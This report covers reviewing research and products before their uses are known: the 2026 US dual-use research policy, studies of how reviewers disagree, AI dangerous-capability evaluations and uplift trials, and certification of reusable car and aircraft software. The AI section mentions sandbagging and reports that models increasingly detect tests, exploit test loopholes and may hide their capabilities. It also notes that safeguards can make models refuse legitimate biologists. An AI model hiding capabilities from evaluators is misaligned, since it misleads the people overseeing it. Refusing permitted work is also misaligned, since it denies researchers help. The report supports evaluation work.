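| Making the agent more stable, transmissible or easy to spread | Transmissibility and, in part, weaponisation |
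| Changing which hosts or tissues it infects | Host range |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | None |
| Creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

The first row includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

Research is prohibited if it both "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that strains hospitals or heavy losses in agricultural trade. The first condition can apply even if the scientists did not intend the outcome. The second should exempt most routine work with *E. coli*.

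"Potential" research is work that could lead to one of the outcomes and to such consequences. The government may fund it, but only after an independent body has checked that it is not the prohibited kind. The policy defines research as having "potential" if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But it gives no figure for "non-trivial" or "substantial", so two reviewers who both put the chance of an outcome at 10% could still disagree about whether the policy forbids the project.

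Under a footnote to the definition of prohibited research, reviewers should weigh contributions to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, so even the ban seems to depend on a judgment about benefits.

#### From attestation to audit

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to this in writing. The institution certifies the application. If the project may qualify, the scientist and an institutional review body of at least five experts must analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding it, the scientist and the review body prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment and safeguarding its materials and results. One independent body serving the whole government reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. In an emergency,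 or when national security requires it, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days.

Most proposals will presumably stop at the first step, with a scientist attesting that neither definition applies. The independent body "may" audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, chosen at random. The 25% is a maximum, and the policy sets no minimum. At the full rate, a scientist who wrongly attests has a one-in-four chance of an audit. If ten scientists do so in the same year, the chance that auditors look at one or more of them is

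$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

Random audits would therefore be a modest deterrent, but they would be a good way to estimate how many projects the system misses. By the rule of three, finding no wrong attestations in 1,000 audits would suggest an error rate below about 0.3%, if the auditors can recognise wrong attestations.

#### When the risk changes

Approval is not final. If a project ever appears to meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and inform the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A project that has passed independent review must also stop if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. A discovery in another laboratory could presumably count as such a change. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose their current funding and be barred from federal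 life-science funds for up to five years.

This corrects a weakness of any judgment made in advance, but only while a project is running. If a new technique makes an already published paper easier to misuse, there is no project left to halt.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. This is a clear point to intervene, because making a microbe requires a laboratory, and federally funded laboratories have reviewers. But software is much easier to copy than a microbe, and whoever eventually uses a design may not need federal money. For now, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor biology and AI, while AI developers run their own tests for biological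 misuse.

Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Department heads have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue their own guidance. News searches in early December found no guidance from any agency. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) concerns a separate measure, a draft biosafety policy from August. The funding suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

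### Do reviewers agree?

The system depends on different reviewers reaching similar verdicts about similar projects. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested this in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* with 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. Each assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. The projects used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops, built proteins from unnatural components, improved a fungus that kills cockroaches, and made the psychedelic drug psilocybin in bacteria. Other experts had chosen these projects because they thought them worth reviewing, but neither the 2014 nor the 2024 policy would have required a review, because the projects involved none of the listed agents or outcomes.

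The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts did not appear to agree with one another more than the students did. When Greene and colleagues asked what percentage of current synthetic biology could be dual use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

The participants also considered eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. On average, two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on whether to recommend a given precaution 60% of the time. This is close to chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight, or about 30%, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree

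$$0.30^2 + 0.70^2 = 58\%$$

of the time. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

Institutions use panels, which may be more consistent than individuals. But a panel can also lack an important point of view by chance. Two of eight experts wanted to stop the insect project, and one of eight wanted to stop the psilocybin project. If those shares are typical, the chance that a panel of five includes nobody who would stop the project is

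$$(1 - 2/8)^5 \approx 24\% \quad\text{and}\quad (1 - 1/8)^5 \approx 51\%.$$

These figures are very rough because they are based on only eight experts. The true share who would stop the insect project could be as low as 3%, which would make the first result 85%, or as high as 65%, which would make it less than 1%.

Greene and colleagues give good reasons why their study may exaggerate the disagreement. They chose borderline projects, and reviewers could not discuss them or ask the scientists for more information. But when a group already agrees, discussion tends to make its members more certain, so it won't necessarily bring out an objection that no one has raised.

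Agreement among reviewers does not guarantee a good verdict either. The experts rated the cockroach project's risk at only 1.6 out of 5 on average, and none wanted to stop it. The competition's organisers consider it a near miss, and they introduced new rules on gain-of-function work the following year. The project's methods might be adapted to enhance other pathogens. The students had addressed the spread of the fungus but not that possibility.

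Some of the disagreement may come from unstated context, as it does when people grade AI answers. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk rating of 3.5, and experts gave it 1.8. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as misuse. They recommend that reviewers write down which harm they expect and how it would come about, and that institutions give reviewers basic information about who might misuse research. A later reader could then see that a "low risk" verdict referred to, say, terrorism and didn't consider theft by drug dealers. Making reviewers think harder may not be enough, since the students' average ratings barely changed after they answered a long set of official questions about each project's harms and benefits.

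There is less evidence about real reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department's procedures for pathogen research were generally consistent with US biosafety guidance, but that the department published little about the results. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said they supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year with the agents on the dual-use list. Under the separate rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens, NIH had referred only four projects for department-level review by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes, and the fourth received no funding. In 2023, GAO had recommended that the department develop standard terms so that officials would identify such projects consistently, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

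GAO audited the procedures but did not reassess the projects, so it could not tell whether the reviewers' decisions were right. It recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its reviews, which would at least let others look for errors. The new independent body will have to report its recommendations publicly every year, though it may leave out sensitive information.

### Missed projects and chilled research

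Reviewers have flagged little research for possible misuse. Rappert reports that three of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals received an additional security review. The publisher of *Nature* identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. Epstein finds the four department-level reviews hard to reconcile with biosafety professionals' survey accounts of how much of this research is under way.

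Rappert offers several explanations. Reviewers look at one paper at a time, and each adds only a little to what scientists already know. Reviewers also take the benefits of research for granted but expect evidence of risks. Scientists make the first assessment of their own work, which gives them a conflict of interest, and few know much about potential attackers. Rappert suggests examining whole lines of research when funders decide what to support. The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, for example, came at the end of a long series of funded studies, and funders could have asked at any stage whether to continue.

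Estimates of how common dangerous research is vary widely. The experts in Greene and colleagues' study estimated, on average, that 46% of synthetic biology has dual-use potential, more than a thousand times the rate at *Nature*'s publisher. The two figures cover different fields, though, and the experts were far from unanimous. Greene and colleagues themselves believe that the large majority of synthetic biology projects have little or no such potential.

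Formal reviews record only part of what happens. In a 2007 survey, nearly one in six American life scientists said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, though only 16% of the people contacted completed the survey. NIH's infectious-disease institute lets applicants modify or remove work that would otherwise need a department-level review. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin decided not to publish its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. None of this shows up as a refusal, so a low number of refusals is weak evidence of whether the system works or does nothing. Random audits of negative attestations would provide more direct evidence.

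The 2026 policy has also revived the opposite complaint, that oversight stops useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording. One of them, Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage all infectious-disease research. In September, 40 projects that agencies had paused in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

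The American Society for Microbiology says that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). However, the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that high-risk gain-of-function work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

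The tuberculosis projects are a reasonable test of the new rules. If reviewers apply the condition about societal consequences sensibly, they should clear many of them quickly. Until then, a scientist with a borderline idea has to guess what an undefined term covers, risking five years without federal funding, and may well choose another topic. That loss would go unnoticed, like the changes scientists already make for security reasons, because nobody records experiments that were never proposed.

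Practitioners at Gillum and colleagues' workshop repeatedly asked for real cases, with an explanation of what had caused concern in each. Agencies could have several panels classify such cases before adding them to their guidance. Disagreements between panels would reveal unclear terms before anyone lost a grant because of them.

Clearer terms would still not bind every institution. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must check all their life-science research against the definitions, including work that others pay for. Those without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to do so, and a complete ban would need a new law. Some workshop participants feared that research would move to places with less oversight.

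## How are AI models tested for dangerous capabilities before their users are known?

Reviewers of a grant application can judge the experiment it describes, but a general-purpose AI model comes with no such plan. So before release, its developer has to imagine a harmful project, work out what help someone would need with it, and test whether the model can provide that help. Researchers call this kind of test a capability evaluation.

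Developers publish the test results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic describes how it assessed chemical and biological weapons risks in enough detail for readers to follow an assessment from the first assumption to the decision.

### From a threat to a test

Every assessment begins with a threat model, which describes how someone could use a capability to cause harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which covers practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that developers usually write threat models with outside specialists. They draw on past cases and forecasts of AI capabilities. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and an AI model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic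 technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers new weapons, and an AI model crosses it if it can replace one of a few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

Both thresholds therefore specify the user's skill, and CB-2 also specifies the user's funding. Neither includes an estimate of how many such people exist or how many would try. In the sum over uses, Anthropic picks two uses with very large losses and leaves out the share of total use each makes up, much as Shevlane and colleagues recommended.

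Specialists then divide the route into steps and look for the ones that stop most people. Suppose a project has five steps, and somebody working without AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 5% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is

$$0.9^4 \times 0.05 \approx 3.3\%.$$

Suppose a task has five steps, and a person has a 90% chance of completing each of the four easy ones and a 5% chance of completing the hard one. Their chance of completing the whole task is about 3%. A model that makes the four easy steps certain raises this only to 5%, while a model that raises only the hard step to 50% raises it to 33%. Yet a test that averaged success over the five steps would give nearly the same score with either model, 81% with the first and 82% with the second. Which step is hard also depends on the person. A chemist and a programmer get stuck at different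 steps, so anyone who picks one step as the bottleneck is also assuming which skills the user has.

The Forum describes three kinds of assessment. The one that takes the least work compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker throughout, the developer can stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can get people past a step that specialists consider decisive. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of much of a dangerous project, some with the model and some without it. This takes much longer, but it doesn't depend on specialists having picked the right bottleneck.

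Testers cannot test the real project, so they build substitutes, each of which adds assumptions about the user. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctoral-level training each worked with an expert in language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' missing expertise in this scenario.

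Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so there is no direct comparison with teams that lacked it, and five teams are too few to say much about specialists in general. The exercise also represents one particular kind of attacker, who is highly educated, has an AI expert at hand and stops after 16 hours.

### Why a failed test is harder to interpret

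If a model completes a valid task it hasn't seen before, it has the ability the task tests. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misunderstood the prompt, run out of time or been unlucky. Elicitation is the effort testers make to rule out those other explanations.

The most obvious obstacle to testing is that models refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on an earlier, "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse them. Even this version occasionally refused or did poorly on harmful biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some scientific weaknesses, such as overoptimistic plans, were worse in this version than in the finished model. Removing the safeguards may therefore have removed some ability too, which would make the finished model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

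A persistent user can also succeed at a task the model failed in testing. On a task that involved designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model eight attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight times with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$, but a user who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy with a software exploit, because it either runs or doesn't, and much harder with a biological plan. Persistence therefore helps a skilled user more. Experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 reported that people who knew how to challenge its advice caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

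A failed test is reassuring only under several assumptions:

- The model was really trying. Developers remove refusals and look for "sandbagging", which means deliberate underperformance.
- Later users won't get much more out of the model than the testers did. Developers provide tools, long time limits and expert prompting. In one version of the RNA task, Anthropic also gave the model eight graded reports of earlier attempts, and its scores improved on every measure.
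- The substitute is no harder than the real step, and users can't easily get past that step some other way. Here developers depend mostly on specialists' judgment.
- The result will still hold after release. Anthropic tests several versions during training, but new tools and further training by users can add abilities later.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often exploit loopholes in tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. They also more often distinguish tests from real use, and may hide what they can do when they recognise a test. The main concern in the report is that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

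Developers can add safeguards without first proving that a model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did this in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would give meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting a model's failure on a test. But the models may also refuse requests from legitimate biologists because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

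### Question sets, agent tasks and trials

Evidence from question sets is the quickest to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, includes questions about practical laboratory problems, often with images. Specialists write such questions in technical language, so a good score shows what the model could offer someone who knows what to ask. In agent tasks, the model gets a goal, tools and time to work alone, so the result depends very little on the user's skill. This is appropriate if future users will hand over the work, but the score can overstate the danger if they must do part of it by hand.

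Controlled trials measure "uplift", or how much a model improves what people can do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. These trials provide the most direct evidence of uplift, but only for people like the participants, using the models available at the time.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. Two early trials, one in 2024 with 15 teams and another with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. In a later trial with models released in 2025, the uplift ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

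By early 2026, researchers had also tested novices on computer-based biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is evidently a ratio of odds, since accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.05 without AI and 0.28 with it. The expert average in Anthropic's version of the test is 0.22. These tests don't measure whether people who can answer such questions can also do the work in a laboratory.

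### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how LLM assistance affects novices' laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

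The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

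The main outcome was success at all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

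The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate group of forecasters and subject experts predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of succeeding at all three tasks is the product of three probabilities, so a couple of lucky participants can change the result, and that single tasks are more informative.

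AI seemed to help somewhat on single tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

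Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those using AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and participants who used the AI more did no better at growing cells.

#### Missing skill or bad advice?

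One explanation for these results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better text from a better model might not help much. Another explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, or that novices asked them poor questions. The difference matters to an overseer because the next model could overcome these problems, but probably not a lack of tacit knowledge.

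Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA task with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 ended up with the right materials and method, so a lack of hands-on skill probably does not explain all the failures.

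The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 out of 29), compared with 21% from the original count. The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they handled badly written prompts less well. Rodriguez and colleagues expect trials with newer models to find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise caution biosecurity professionals against relying on lack of laboratory experience as a barrier.

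#### Which users did the trial represent?

The trial was harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could do all three. But they had a free laboratory, and they never had to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

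*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on participants' ability to grow cells, but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the comparison covered a narrow range of experience.

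A trial of cyberattacks deals better with unknown users because it studies people at several skill levels. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them with AI, and the design allows a separate estimate for each skill level. Once the model's users are known, an overseer could use the estimate for their level.

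Trials also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost \$1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. That is comparable to the cost of question sets, which METR puts at about \$0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and \$2.9 million for a broader biology test, LAB-Bench. But a developer can rerun a question set on every new model in a day or so, while a laboratory trial needs new participants and another eight weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models in their trial were out of date. Two months later, in a virology trial with Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with the model working as an agent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card.

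### Scores, thresholds and the decision

For its automated tests, Anthropic sets a level in advance at which it considers a result notable. Mythos 5.1 passed most of these levels.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.22, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Designs that pass DNA suppliers' screening | All ten targets | One of ten |
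| RNA sequence design | Above 75% of 57 human participants | Passed |
| Predicting which modified gene-therapy viruses will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

Several of these tests no longer distinguish well between new models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56, so the choice of software affected the results as much as the choice of model. All three models scored more than twice the expert average. The models in April's comparison had already scored from 0.79 to 1.00 on the long virology tasks.

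The screening test has a different defect. Its automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would do nothing in a laboratory, so the low score in the table is only weakly reassuring. Anthropic plans to drop this test. For the RNA task, Anthropic has added new measures because the old ones no longer distinguished well between recent models.

With fewer useful automated tests left, evaluators rely more on people's impressions. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet rated any model a 4.

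No formula determines from these results whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic says it's difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, and treats it as if it does. It therefore uses real-time filters, controls who may bypass them, and secures the model against theft. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported earlier findings and gave badly calibrated technical advice. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had for Mythos 5. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 verdict "a much less clear judgment" than before.

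Mythos 5.2 received the same verdict in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has specified which higher score would have reversed it. In one exercise reported in the card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated limit, a developer can always describe the latest result as a modest improvement on the last one. However, as the virology scores show, a model can pass a fixed limit without becoming able to do what the limit was meant to represent. Naming the limit in advance would at least force the developer to explain why passing it didn't count.

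The same dispute is sharper over AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Models now score too close to the top of the company's most concrete tests of this for those tests to measure further progress. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic instead relied on its judgments that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. Because METR's estimate is so close to a doubling and its range extends well beyond that, it can't establish that the model is below the threshold.

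### More dangerous than what?

Uplift always depends on what a model is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared people using AI with people using the internet. A developer about to release a model may care more about its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the AI models people can already use. As with any refusal, withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is cheap and easy to get.

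Developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, have particular reason to use this measure. They can't filter requests on other people's computers, so they can't use the kind of safeguards that Anthropic relies on, but they can still train the model to refuse. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

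Refusal rates don't show how much more a new model helps people than existing models do. A trial can measure this by giving half the participants the new model and the other half an existing one, but a small trial detects only very large differences. Suppose ten people used each model, and five succeeded with the new one and two with the existing one. If the models were equally helpful, chance alone would give the new one an advantage at least that large about one time in six.

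Measuring only marginal risk can also miss a gradual rise. If each of five successive releases makes a harmful project 20% more likely to succeed than the best model before it, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. But by the fifth release, the chance of success is $1.2^5 \approx 2.5$ times what it was at the start. Also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as people with only the internet, would reveal the rise. The Forum's least demanding assessment has the same problem if developers keep replacing the older, safe model with the newest one they have approved.

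*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that marginal risk is a useful measure but criticises how developers apply it. Most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools, and even a careful comparison at release doesn't show how much harm will follow. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around the model's safeguards, which further training can weaken. Two models with equal scores at release may therefore pose very different risks after users modify them.

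The framework recommends new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially. A developer can do this for its own changes. But many of the important changes to an open-weight model happen on computers the developer never sees, and if a new test gives a worrying result, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

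## How is a software component certified before its final system is known?

Suppliers of software for cars and aircraft often finish a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. Unlike the developer of an open-weight AI model, they can count on a professional integrator, the company that builds the component into a particular vehicle and has to show that the result is safe. The supplier does part of the safety work in advance and leaves the rest to the integrator. It gives the integrator its assumptions of use, the conditions that must be met for the supplier's evidence to hold.

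The supplier can't do all the work in advance, because safety is a property of the whole system. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate describe a program that estimates a heavy vehicle's remaining fuel. The program has no mass or energy, so it can't hurt anyone directly. But a wrong estimate can lead a driver to run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are hard to control once the engine stops. In a vehicle that is easy to steer without power, the same error might be only a nuisance.

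Suppliers want some form of approval for the component itself because producing and checking safety evidence costs far more than writing the software. If every customer must repeat that work, reusing the code saves little. The chipmaker Renesas reports that it develops most of its safety products without a specific vehicle in mind.

### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, normally starts with the vehicle and works down to its parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) illustrates this with an airbag. The carmaker identifies a hazard, such as the airbag going off by accident, and sets the goal that it should inflate only in a crash that requires it. Engineers turn the goal into a design, for example with two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits that must both close, and then derive hardware and software requirements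 from the design. The carmaker also rates each goal by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and how well they could control it. The ratings run from A to D, and D requires the strictest development.

A supplier without a vehicle has to invent the first steps. The standard calls the resulting product a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, applied the process to software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a large bucket, to a preset position:

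1. They assumed a vehicle with a lifting arm, a control lever, a button for automatic positioning, and sensors for speed and arm angle.
2. They assumed two hazards. The arm could move unexpectedly, or leaking hydraulic fluid could form a flammable mist.
3. They derived six safety requirements. For example, the software must switch off at high speed and must stop the arm within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the preset position.
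4. They developed the software and gathered evidence for each requirement from tests, inspection and an analysis of how failures spread.
5. They recorded what the software needs from its surroundings. One condition is that the integrator sets a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, above which the software switches off.

In the car industry, the supplier lists the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use in a safety manual. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier must also list the steps it left out and justify each omission. For example, the supplier can test the component's robustness, but the carmaker has to validate the complete vehicle.

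According to ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electronics industry's association, the integrator next derives safety requirements from the real vehicle, compares them with the ones the supplier assumed, and checks every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the integrator analyses the consequences. It can then change the vehicle, have the component changed, add a safety measure elsewhere, or justify departing from the manual. If none of these works, it needs a different component. A violated assumption invalidates the supplier's safety argument even if the software is unchanged.

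Šljivo and colleagues used their software in two wheel loaders. The larger one works on closed construction sites, so its speed limit could be set at 20 km/h. The smaller one also works outside such sites, and its limit was set at 10 km/h. Stopping the arm accurately was a safety requirement only for the smaller machine, because the larger one's work doesn't need much precision. To meet the software's assumptions about accuracy, the smaller machine needed a better angle sensor and a way to detect errors in the stored position.

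The standard gives little guidance on how to do this, and ISO describes the part that covers these elements as informative only. In *Safety Element out of Context*, Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012) complained that requirements based on assumptions are ambiguous, which makes it hard to settle who in the supply chain is responsible for what. In *Systematic Application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, Ruiz, Melzi and Kelly (2015) still found no systematic process in the standard.

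ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, but software that plans a car's path can work as designed and still produce a dangerous path. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the out-of-context approach to such a planner under a related standard, ISO 21448. Here the supplier also documents the planner's known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and the carmaker checks the assumptions when it builds the planner into a car.

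### The American rule for aircraft software

*Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out a voluntary method for reusing software and its safety evidence across companies. Previously, a supplier had to repeat the work for each system or trace its evidence back through an earlier approval and argue that the evidence still applied. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

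The method builds on DO-178B, an industry document with a list of objectives for airborne software. For each objective, the supplier states how much credit it wants, what it assumes about later use, what evidence it has and what the integrator still has to do. An invented example for an operating system might include these three rows:

| Objective | Credit | Supplier's assumption | Work left to the integrator |
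|---|---|---|---|
| The source code follows the coding rules | Full | Nobody changes the source code | None |
| The program copes with unexpected input | Partial | The compiler and its settings stay the same | Repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer |
| The software's requirements fit those of the whole system | None | None | All of it |

A supplier can claim full credit for an objective only if the integrator has nothing more to do to meet it. Otherwise the supplier can claim only partial credit, even if it has specified the remaining work in detail. The integrator must also confirm the assumptions, and if one is false, the integrator gets no credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption.

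The supplier writes a data sheet listing the component's functions, limitations, assumptions, configuration and unsolved problems. The integrator learns from it what to check. Calculating the whole system's reliability from figures for its parts is a separate task.

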